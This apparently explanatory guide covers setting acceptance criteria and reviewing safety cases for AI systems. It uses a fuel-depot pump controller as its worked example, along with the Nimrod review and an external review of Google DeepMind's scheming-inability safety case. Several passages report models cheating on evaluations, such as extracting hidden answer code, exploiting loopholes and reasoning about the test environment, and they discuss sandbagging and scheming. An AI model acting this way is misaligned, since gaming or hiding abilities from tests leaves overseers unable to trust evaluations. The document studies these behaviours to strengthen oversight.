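The version entry matters more for AI than for valves, because a developer can change how a model behaves by rewording its instructions or giving it another tool. The old results then describe a system that is no longer in use.

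The scoring rule does not count it as a success if the pump kept going but a sensor closed a valve, even though the depot's engineers would be tempted to do so because nothing spilled. The safety case already relies on the sensors as separate safeguards, so giving the AI system credit for them would count them twice.

Engineers who look for equipment faults only after a failed run will discard some failed runs but no passing ones. The depot's technician therefore checks every run for such faults without knowing whether it passed.

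The last common gap is failing to specify what happens if the result is inconclusive. If the team ran out of time after 1,500 clean runs, those runs would support a limit of about 1 in 500. That is all the safety case strictly needs, so a manager could argue that the safety margin was unnecessary. The record prevents this by requiring that the drivers stay in charge if there are too few runs.

### Who sets the threshold and who sees it first

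The risk acceptor, who at the depot is the site director, should set the threshold. The threshold determines how often the families across the road depend on the level sensors alone, so setting it means deciding what risk people should bear. Engineers should advise on what a test can measure and how much it would cost. If they set the threshold themselves, they would probably choose one they expected the system to meet, since they know best what it can do.

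The person setting the threshold also has to consider how often people will use the system. A rate of one harmful action per 1,000 uses would mean about one every two years at the depot, but 1,000 a day for a chatbot with a million conversations a day.

The reviewer should see the record before testing, when an objection is easy to address and nobody knows whom it will help. Suppose the reviewer notices that the logs contain hardly any winter deliveries. Adding some before the test might take an afternoon. After 2,995 clean runs, the same remark would look like an attempt to change the rules, and the reviewer might hesitate to make it. For much the same reason, psychology journals that accept Registered Reports have reviewers judge the plan first. A reviewer with a dated copy of the plan can also check the final report against it, which hardly anyone did for medical trials until Goldacre's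 team tried it.

At this stage, the reviewer should judge whether meeting the criterion would support the claim. Froome's limit on advice still applies, so the reviewer can point out the missing winter deliveries but should leave the engineers to redesign the test. The reviewer also should not choose the threshold, because they would then be judging the evidence against their own standard.

### Why the test needs 2,995 runs

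If the system fails in a proportion *p* of deliveries, the chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The depot wants a test that a system failing 1 time in 1,000 would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the depot needs 2,995 clean runs. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this test at most 5 per cent of the time, and a worse system would pass even less often. This is what 95 per cent confidence means here, and it differs from a 95 per cent chance that the system is safe. For small failure rates, the number of clean runs needed at this confidence level is about three divided by the rate.

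Suppose the system's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The test is meant to pass such a system only 5 per cent of the time, when no failures occur in 2,995 runs. The chance of exactly one failure is about 15 per cent, so if someone finds a plausible reason to excuse one failure, the chance of passing rises to about 20 per cent. The chance of exactly two failures is about 22 per cent, so excusing up to two raises the chance of passing to about 42 per cent.

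The depot could allow for a failure or two if it planned a longer test from the start.

| Failures forgiven | Chance that a system failing 1 time in 1,000 passes, if the team forgives them after 2,995 runs | Runs needed to keep that chance at 5 per cent | Chance that a system failing 1 time in 10,000 passes the longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2,995 | 74% |
| One | 20% | 4,742 | 92% |
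| Two | 42% | 6,294 | 97% |

The last column shows why honest engineers want to excuse failures. A system ten times better than the depot requires would still fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time, and its designers would be right to blame bad luck. If simulated runs are cheap, the director would do better to choose one of the longer tests, as long as he or she does so before seeing the results.

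All these figures assume that each run is a fresh draw from the deliveries the system will meet in use. If a team replayed 30 deliveries 100 times each and the system behaved the same way on each replay, the 3,000 runs would provide only 30 independent results. Thirty clean results rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. Random draws from ordinary use also reveal little about deliberate attacks, because an attacker will keep trying whatever works.

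### How much a scoring rule can change

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

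| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three cases. If METR had been free to choose a rule after seeing the results, it could have reported a fairly ordinary model or an astonishing one. Because it already had a standard rule, readers know which figure to compare with its earlier results.

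A standard rule does not make a poor measurement reliable, however, and METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and there were few of these to begin with. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the set are meant to take 16 hours or more.

The cautious way to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. A customer who wants honest work from a model should count cheating as failure. But if a developer claims that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous, counting cheating as failure lowers the capability estimate and helps the developer's case. Finding a hidden answer is also a skill that an attacker might value. A safety test could reasonably count such attempts as successes, or report the score both ways and apply the threshold to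 the higher one.

Suppose a developer's policy required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 30 hours (an invented threshold). GPT-5.6 Sol would need them at 71 or 270 hours, but not at 11.3. Even under METR's standard rule, which gives the 11.3-hour estimate, the upper end of the confidence interval is 40 hours, so the model would avoid the stronger safeguards only if the policy used the best estimate. A criterion record should therefore state which figure the threshold applies to. The upper end is safer for a claim that a model *lacks* an ability, because a small or noisy test then counts against the developer.

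After its main measurement failed, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement is sensible, but when a release decision depends on such a test, the record should list in advance the other evidence that will count if the result is unusable.

Cheating remains common in some newer models and rare in others. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that tested how often models exploit loopholes to score well. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A rule for scoring cheating would hardly affect Astra's results on such tests but could determine Gemini's.

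### What AI developers have committed to

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest thing to a general requirement for AI acceptance criteria. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the Code's safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing.

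Commitment 4 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, covers the decision to accept risk. For each major risk, a developer must normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method works.

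The developer must also add a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, testers failed to bring out everything it can do, or people get round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed and must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

Most of the entries in the depot's record have some counterpart in these rules, but the timing requirement is weaker. A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. By then it may have seen most of its test results, so it could meet the deadline and still have chosen its tiers to fit them. The developer also chooses its own tiers and may estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". METR (2025) has published a free framework template, based largely on the code, with a section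 on deciding whether risk is acceptable, but a company still has to fill in the placeholders itself.

Most developers have not defined their acceptance criteria very precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

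Developers explain who decides whether to proceed much better than which results would determine the decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to proceed, but eight scored 10 per cent or less for numerical risk thresholds. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. None scored above 10 per cent for measurable limits on how often safeguards may fail, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get round them.

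OpenAI came closer than most to setting a usable threshold. For AI that improves itself, one of its signs of danger was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. It also defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No one, including OpenAI, said what probability of such harm they would accept.

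No developer described a process for choosing how much risk to tolerate, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance on that choice. None scored above 25 per cent for letting third parties vet or contribute to its test protocols. Outsiders therefore have little influence over the risk threshold or the tests, even at companies that later invite them to examine the results.

The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had published, so a company with good internal records could score badly. They also chose a demanding standard and weighted its parts by their own judgement. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They published the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them. The individual gaps deserve more weight than the totals, because readers can easily verify that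 a number is missing.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, replacing the version that the study assessed, and several other developers have also updated theirs. The most recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, while the other five received between D and F. These grades can't show whether frameworks have improved since the earlier study, because the panel used a different scale and a different set of companies. The panel found that the newer frameworks were fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, and it urged the four leading companies to adopt measurable ones.

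### Binding tests and exploratory evidence

A fixed criterion covers only the hazards that somebody foresaw. The depot's record, for instance, does not mention two tankers connecting at once. An organisation can deal with this by keeping two kinds of evidence apart, binding tests and exploratory testing. The criterion record lists the binding tests, which the system has to pass. In exploratory testing, engineers try whatever they choose, with no threshold fixed beforehand.

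Exploratory results can count against the system, but they can't make up for a failed binding test. If an engineer finds that the AI system leaves the pump running when two tankers connect, the director should hold the system back, even if the record doesn't cover that case. But if the engineer finds that the system handles storms very well, that does not cancel a failure in the 2,995 runs.

Someone who tries hundreds of odd situations will eventually see something alarming by chance. When that happens, the depot can keep the system out of use while it writes a criterion for the new situation and tests the system against it in fresh runs, with a binding result.

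The EU code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour alongside planned evaluations. Few developers promise anything similar in their frameworks. All twelve in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored 10 per cent or less for committing to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Dropping fixed thresholds would not help fill that gap.

Engineers who know the test can also tune the system to it. The depot's supplier could train its AI system on the same three years of logs, and the system might pass without handling unfamiliar deliveries any better. The usual defence is to publish the rules but keep the cases secret. The reviewer could draw the 2,995 deliveries after the supplier has frozen the version, and draw new ones for any later attempt. The record should also require the team to report every attempt.

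Secret cases offer less protection if a model can recognise that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and warned that future models might become better at evading detection. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary test before release, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The depot can check more easily, by keeping a driver beside the pump for the first few months and comparing the system's behaviour there with its behaviour in the simulator.

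A harder problem is that a company can choose a threshold it already knows it will pass. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores would not detect this. If a lenient threshold is written down, other people can at least object to it, and they can object more effectively if the company shows how it derived the number. The depot's 1 in 500 follows from its limit on overflows, so a neighbour could check the calculation. None of the twelve developers fully justified the claim that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk within its stated tolerance.

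The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks in the study also let each company consider, when setting its safeguards, whether competitors had released similarly dangerous models with weaker ones. This has some logic, since one company's caution achieves less if the same danger is available elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, standards can fall across the industry without any company exceeding a threshold.

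A team may also loosen a threshold because it can't afford to test a stricter one. Supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, while a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A team that can afford only the smaller test should still record the limit that safety requires, state that testing alone cannot support it, and make up the difference with other safeguards and evidence.

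Criteria for AI also go out of date quickly. A test set with five tasks of 16 hours or more can't reliably show whether a model has passed a 30-hour threshold, however sensible that threshold was originally. Anthropic's change of policy is a less clear example of this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's main reason for the new version was that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Better tests would not have answered this argument about competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening similar commitments.

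Criteria that can become outdated need an expiry date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review. The EU code requires developers to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner after a serious incident or a material change in the risk. They must also record any changes and the reasons for them. New criteria should apply only from the next test onwards, because a company that can revise them while results are coming in has not set them in advance. The depot's record could expire after a year, or as soon as the supplier changes the underlying model. The drivers would then operate the pump themselves until the system had passed a new test.

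## Carrying out the review

After the producer has finished testing and written the safety case, the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. British nuclear companies share a procedure for this in *Peer Review of Safety Cases*, a Safety Directors Forum guide (fifth issue, dated March 2022 in the Nuclear Institute's *SDF Publications*). The guide gives rules on reviewers' independence and the order in which a reviewer should work.

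Suppose the depot's AI system has stopped the pump in all 2,995 simulated deliveries, and the controls engineer sends the safety case to the reviewer. The table lists the guide's steps and how this reviewer might carry them out.

| Step in the guide | At the depot |
|---|---|
| Check that earlier quality checks are done | Confirm that a colleague has reworked the sums and compared the report with the simulator's records |
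| Write a plan | Decide what to read and whom to question, with most of the time going to the AI system because it is new |
| List the expected hazards before reading | Walk round the yard, talk to the drivers and write down what could go wrong |
| Start from the premise that the activity is not safe | Ask what in the case would change that view |
| Read the case twice | Read straight through for the argument, then again with the test records alongside |
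| Clarify | Ask the engineers about anything that is unclear |
| Comment | Write down each concern and the claim it affects |
| Report | Tell the site director whether the evidence supports the claim and which concerns remain |

Checking the earlier work first saves the reviewer time. A reviewer who receives a draft full of arithmetic mistakes will spend days on them and may have little attention left for the argument.

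Assuming that a system is unsafe matters most when its safety case is short and vague. Reviewers who assume that the system is safe look for mistakes, and such a case contains few. If they instead assume that it is unsafe, the case has to persuade them otherwise, which a vague case can't do.

Asking questions before writing comments is sensible because some apparent errors are only the reviewer's misunderstandings. But an engineer's spoken explanation isn't enough, and the answer should also go in the safety case. If the reviewer had to ask why the simulator leaves out tankers with two hoses, a manager who opens the safety case in three years will wonder too, and by then the engineer may have left.

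Reviewers often see a case before it is complete, because the project wants to order equipment while the analysis continues. For unfinished work, the Forum prefers a reviewer to "not object" rather than to "accept". Accepting the work implies that the evidence is sufficient, which the reviewer cannot know while some of it doesn't exist, whereas not objecting means only that the reviewer has found no reason to stop the next step. The wording may also affect the reviewer's later judgement. Someone who accepted a pump controller in March would have to contradict themselves to reject it in June, and may judge the new evidence too leniently to avoid that.

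### Finding what is missing

Close reading is a good way to find errors in a safety case but a poor way to find omissions. A reviewer can question a failure rate stated in the case, but can notice a hazard the author never considered only by comparing the case with expectations formed before reading it. A reviewer who reads the case first will tend to base the list of expected hazards on the author's headings, so comparing that list with the case is unlikely to reveal omissions.

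The depot's drivers might mention that the yard loses power several times each winter. The reviewer would then add power cuts to the list, open the safety case and find nothing about them.

Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards nobody has found. Suppose the safety case covers 15 hazards, the reviewer has listed 12, and nine appear on both lists. The case covers three-quarters of the reviewer's hazards. If it also covers three-quarters of all hazards, there are about 20 in total (15 ÷ 0.75). The two lists together contain 18, so about two are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

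This estimate is probably too low, because both people will think of the obvious hazards and may both miss the obscure ones. A small overlap is still a clear warning. If only four of the reviewer's 12 hazards were in the safety case, the estimate would rise to 45, and the reviewer would do better to ask for a new hazard analysis than to go on reading.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led an independent inquiry into the loss, told the nuclear industry that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The fire broke out in an area that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

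*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, examined the Nimrod's safety case in detail. Its executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises all three organisations that worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005.

| Organisation and role | What it did | What it omitted |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the main producer | Wrote the first two phases, and in 2004 gave the impression that it had finished the task properly | Left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose how many |
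| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Sent a poorly briefed representative to the main handover meeting, and signed off the work | Never settled what its role was, and read none of BAE's reports |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which accepted the work and the risk | Put a fairly junior person in charge, signed off BAE's work, then completed the third phase itself | Did not read the reports carefully, follow its own safety plan or properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case |

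The project formally had a separate producer, reviewer and risk acceptor, but each person's signature gave the next a reason not to check the work. QinetiQ's unclear role made this worse, because the project team could believe it had an independent check while QinetiQ believed it had agreed to do less.

The safety case already listed the fatal hazard, a fire risk from the hot-air duct, as Hazard H73. BAE had left it open and unclassified, so anyone who read the entry would have seen that the assessment was unfinished. The project team later rated the hazard "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. The guide's first step is to check that earlier work is complete, and following it would have stopped the review at once.

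The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. As with the depot's fifty trial fillings, a good record rules out only fairly frequent failures. Much of the record also predated the permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling, which British Aerospace fitted in about 1989, twenty years after XV230 entered service. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling.

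*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Spending that much time and money on a safety case evidently does not guarantee that anyone will read it.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", while QinetiQ promised to learn from the report. BAE had a point, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it. But the uncertainty is mainly about where the fuel came from, and Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct named in H73 ignited it. His conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss is less certain, because it also assumes the Ministry would have acted on the finding.

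People who write and inspect safety cases still study the Nimrod. The British military's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, draws on it in a chapter on common pitfalls, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors has an appendix on it.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

A reviewer needs to express doubts in a form the producer can answer. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. "AI is unpredictable" is too general to be a defeater because no test or redesign would resolve it.

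The depot claims that its AI system leaves the pump running in at most 1 delivery in 1,000. A driver's report that the system left a pump running twice last week would be a reason to doubt the claim itself. If the simulator had overwritten the records of 200 runs, the reviewer would have reason to doubt the evidence. If the records were perfect but came from years when the depot used only small tankers, the reviewer could doubt the inference from the simulated deliveries to next year's.

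The producer can answer a defeater by providing new evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim, for instance to small tankers. The producer should record any remaining doubt so that the risk acceptor can see it. Reviewers should also keep answered defeaters on file, because a later change to the system can invalidate the answer and the next reviewer would otherwise have to rediscover the problem.

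The weakness of a list of defeaters is that the producer can dismiss each one as unlikely. A counter-case is a connected argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case does not justify using the system. The depot's reviewer might argue that a power cut would disable the AI system and both level sensors at once. The tanker's pump would keep running because it runs off the lorry's engine, and the driver, who no longer has to watch the tank, would be sitting in the cab. Each of these facts looks harmless in its own chapter of the safety case, but together they mean that the safeguards can all fail for one reason.

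The engineers could rebut this counter-case by showing that the inlet valves spring shut when the power fails. If they can't, the reviewer has found a much more serious problem than any on the original list.

### How far a test result should change a belief

When a system passes a test, the reviewer should ask how often an unsafe system would have passed it as well. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a system is 80 per cent likely to be safe. A safe system would pass a particular test 95 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one would pass 60 per cent of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

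Out of 100 such systems, 80 are safe and 76 of those pass. The other 20 are unsafe and 12 of them pass. So 88 systems pass, of which 76 are safe:

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.76 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.86

A pass raises the reviewer's belief that the system is safe only from 80 to about 86 per cent. A failure lowers it to about 33 per cent, because four of the twelve systems that fail are safe.

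A pass is stronger evidence of safety when the test is better at catching unsafe systems, as the next table shows. The reviewer again starts out 80 per cent confident that the system is safe, and a safe system again passes 95 per cent of the time.

| Chance that an unsafe system passes | Belief in safety after a pass | Belief in safety after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 33% |
| 20% | 95% | 20% |
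| 5% | 99% | 17% |

Repeating the weak test can help, but it would take seven passes in a row to raise the reviewer's belief to 99 per cent, even if the results were unrelated. If an unsafe system passes because it recognises the test, it will pass all seven times for the same reason. The reviewer's belief should then stay near 86 per cent however often the team repeats the test.

In real reviews nobody knows these percentages, and two honest reviewers could choose quite different ones. The calculation still helps them find where they disagree. If one thinks an unsafe system would pass the test 5 per cent of the time and the other thinks 60 per cent, they can discuss what the test measures instead of arguing about whether the result is "reassuring".

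### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) applied these methods to a real AI safety case. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI.

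Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in all. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. METR had much more contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

The team first studied how safety cases work, since some members had never reviewed one. Each member then read the case alone and wrote down their doubts before hearing anyone else's. Next they examined its scope and purpose, drew up their own model of the system, and made their own list of ways it could cause harm. Two members checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. Others weighed the evidence, searched the literature for counter-examples and developed three counter-cases.

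Each member first read the case alone, which was surprisingly productive. Together, their first notes already contained many of the problems that the later analysis developed, and members with more experience of AI and safety work saw more of them. At the end, the team returned to these notes and found four significant points it had not pursued. One was that the case covered only whether the model *could* scheme, not how likely it was to try. An experienced reviewer with only a few days could therefore still be useful if they keep their first list of doubts.

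Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the best humans, and at least basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and its circumstances). It also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. The practical advantage of this argument is that the conclusion still holds if the evidence about one ability turns out to be wrong. But the argument depends on both abilities being necessary, because if a model could do severe harm without stealth, showing that it lacks stealth would prove little.

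The reviewers challenged that premise with two accidents, neither of which involved concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code. Both accidents count against Google DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found only a short analogy with human employees to support that claim. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

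They had to choose that threshold because the safety case did not define severe harm. Other parts of its scope were also unclear. "Internal deployment" might have meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. The "AI model" might have been the language model by itself or the model together with its memory and tools. The abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm, while the main claim in the argument's diagram was that it "could not" cause any. Reviewers need to know which claim the company is making before they can judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

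Two members of the team weighed the evidence by asking whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They published their conclusions in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than as percentages, because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The stealth tests moderately confirmed that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked such stealth in real use. The two members reached much the same verdict on situational awareness. Both found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, though its results were "not directly useful".

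One reason for the weak verdicts is possible sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Google DeepMind's case relied on the model failing tests of dangerous abilities. A model that hid those abilities would also fail, so failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks them. The reviewers objected that the case contained no proof that the model was not sandbagging. Proof is probably too much to ask of any developer, but the case needed some evidence that the model was not sandbagging.

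Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company had accepted the remaining doubts as residual risks. But the company had neither estimated the size of those risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so outsiders could not judge the decision. The safety case was also meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, with no measurable sign that would end its validity sooner. This worried the reviewers because the case depends on a model lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to improve. Planning and an understanding of its own situation, for example, make a model more useful.

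One of the three counter-cases was against using test results to show that a dangerous ability is absent, and another was against the company's reliance on human oversight. The third was that tests of a model can never be enough without evidence about how the company develops and supervises it. This complements Froome's objection to judging safety from the process alone. A reviewer probably needs evidence from both the tests and the process when a model's inner workings are poorly understood.

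The reviewers also praised the safety case for its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and commended Google DeepMind for publishing the tests so that others could use them. They found the case more open about its possible defeaters than most public justifications for releasing frontier models. They thought its gaps reflected the state of the field more than any special failing by the company.

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed Google DeepMind's decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is uncertain how much the gaps should count against the company. The model's published documentation cited the case, but the company's safety framework described its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. Many of the missing documents, such as a hazard log, would be serious omissions if the company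 relied on the case to deploy the model, but minor ones if it meant the case as research. The review appeared almost a year after the safety case, so it could not have influenced the deployment decision.

Barrett and colleagues credit their structured method, Assurance 2.0, with revealing the problems. Team member Robin Bloomfield helped develop the method. The early notes suggest that experienced readers would have found many of the problems without most of the later steps, although everyone had studied the method the week before. Nobody compared the review with an unstructured one. However, the individual findings do not depend on the method's merits, since anyone can check that the safety case does not define severe harm.

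The reviewers spent much of their time working out hazards and system boundaries that Google DeepMind may already have documented. They recommend that a review team in closer contact with the developer send back an inadequate case early and ask for what is missing. A developer in a hurry to release a model could save weeks by supplying this information at the start.

### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

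Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 software experiment with John Knight, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who are asked to argue that a system is safe are likely to find reasons to think so. The Nimrod safety case fits this criticism well, because almost everyone involved started out believing the aircraft was safe.

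Barrett and colleagues adopt Leveson's remedy within the review by setting out to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, which they consider a powerful way to counter the authors' bias. The nuclear guide's premise that the activity is unsafe has the same purpose. The producer may still be biased, but someone else is responsible for making the opposite case.

Another reply is to require the safety case to address doubts about its own conclusion. Under Assurance 2.0, the authors should leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion, so they have to look for defeaters and address them. This resembles the motorcycle case, where an instruction to list weaknesses helped the students. But a producer can list doubts that are easy to answer, and Google DeepMind's example shows that even a candid list may leave the important ones unresolved.

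Haddon-Cave saw what a bad safety case could do but still recommended keeping safety cases. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to bring the work in-house, make it more focused and rename the documents "risk cases". In December 2009, he welcomed the Ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). The Ministry's current guidance still calls them safety cases. Keeping the old name probably does little harm, since people can assume an aircraft is safe whatever the document is called.

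The most persuasive reply is that the bias does not come from the format. Moore's auditors favoured their clients when judging ordinary company accounts, and a team that wrote only a list of hazards could still rate each one too low. A safety case at least sets out the reasoning, so a critic has something specific to challenge. That advantage is lost if the critic signs the case without reading it, as happened with the Nimrod.

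Leveson's remedy can itself bias the reviewer. Engel and Glöckner's participants leaned towards the prosecution after acting as prosecutors, and a reviewer who spends three months trying to show that a system is unsafe may come to believe it on weak evidence. When an accident could kill many people, wrongly judging a system unsafe is usually the better mistake, though it can keep a useful system out of service. The producer should therefore be able to answer the review in writing, and the risk acceptor should read both.

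## Handling missed criteria and disputed findings

In the last example, the depot's AI system passed all 2,995 simulated deliveries. If it had left the pump running in one of them, it would have missed its criterion, and under the criterion record the drivers would keep the job. The engineers would probably find that harsh for a system that worked 2,994 times. The site director could have the engineers fix and retest the system, restrict its use, abandon it, or allow its use despite the failure.

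### Responding to a missed criterion

Fixing and retesting is usually the best choice when the cause is clear and testing takes few resources. The repaired system is a new version, so it needs all 2,995 runs again, on fresh deliveries. Replaying only the delivery that failed would not reveal anything the repair had broken elsewhere.

A retest also gives a bad system a second chance to pass by luck. If the system fails 1 time in 1,000 and the repair does nothing, it has about a 10 per cent chance of passing at least one of the two tests, compared with 5 per cent for a single test. A director who expects to allow one retest can keep the combined chance at about 5 per cent by requiring 3,688 clean runs in each attempt.

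Restricting use after a failure saves most of the project, but the restriction needs an independent reason and its own test. Suppose the failure involved a large tanker, and the engineers propose using the system only for small ones, which made up 2,000 of the runs. Those 2,000 clean runs support a limit of only about 1 in 670, which still misses the director's 1 in 1,000. The failed delivery also took place in the rain, on a Tuesday, with a new driver, and the team can always find a restriction that excludes a single failure, whatever its cause. It therefore needs a reason that doesn't come from the failed run, such as the faster pumps on large tankers, and then a full test on small tankers alone.

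The depot can easily stop because the drivers already do the job. Stopping is much harder for an organisation with no fallback, so the criterion record should make it the default, leaving the people who want to go ahead to justify doing so. The same default works for an unclear result, such as a run whose log is partly unreadable, until new evidence resolves the uncertainty.

### What a deviation record has to show

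A deviation is a recorded departure from a criterion or test plan that has already been set, and a waiver is permission to proceed despite a deviation. The depot's engineers have a reasonable argument for a waiver. One failure in 2,995 runs gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 630 at 95 per cent confidence, which is below the 1 in 500 that the safety case allows.

The arithmetic is right, but the director chose 1 in 1,000 because a simulator never quite matches a real yard, and the simulator is no better now than it was before the test. A waiver would use up most of the safety margin. If the director grants one, the record should clearly show that loss.

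| Entry | What the depot writes |
|---|---|
| Criterion and result | No failures allowed in 2,995 runs; one occurred |
| Cause | The supplier suspects one line of code but has not reproduced the failure |
| Effect on the safety claim | The runs support 1 in 630 instead of 1 in 1,000 |
| Extra safeguard | A driver stands at the pump with a stop button |
| Limits | Small tankers, in daylight |
| End | After 60 days, or at once if the pump runs on in a real delivery |
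| Other deviations in force | One level sensor is overdue for calibration |
| Reviewer's opinion | Acceptable only while the driver is at the pump |
| Objections | One engineer wants the cause found first |
| Requested and approved by | The controls engineer; the site director |

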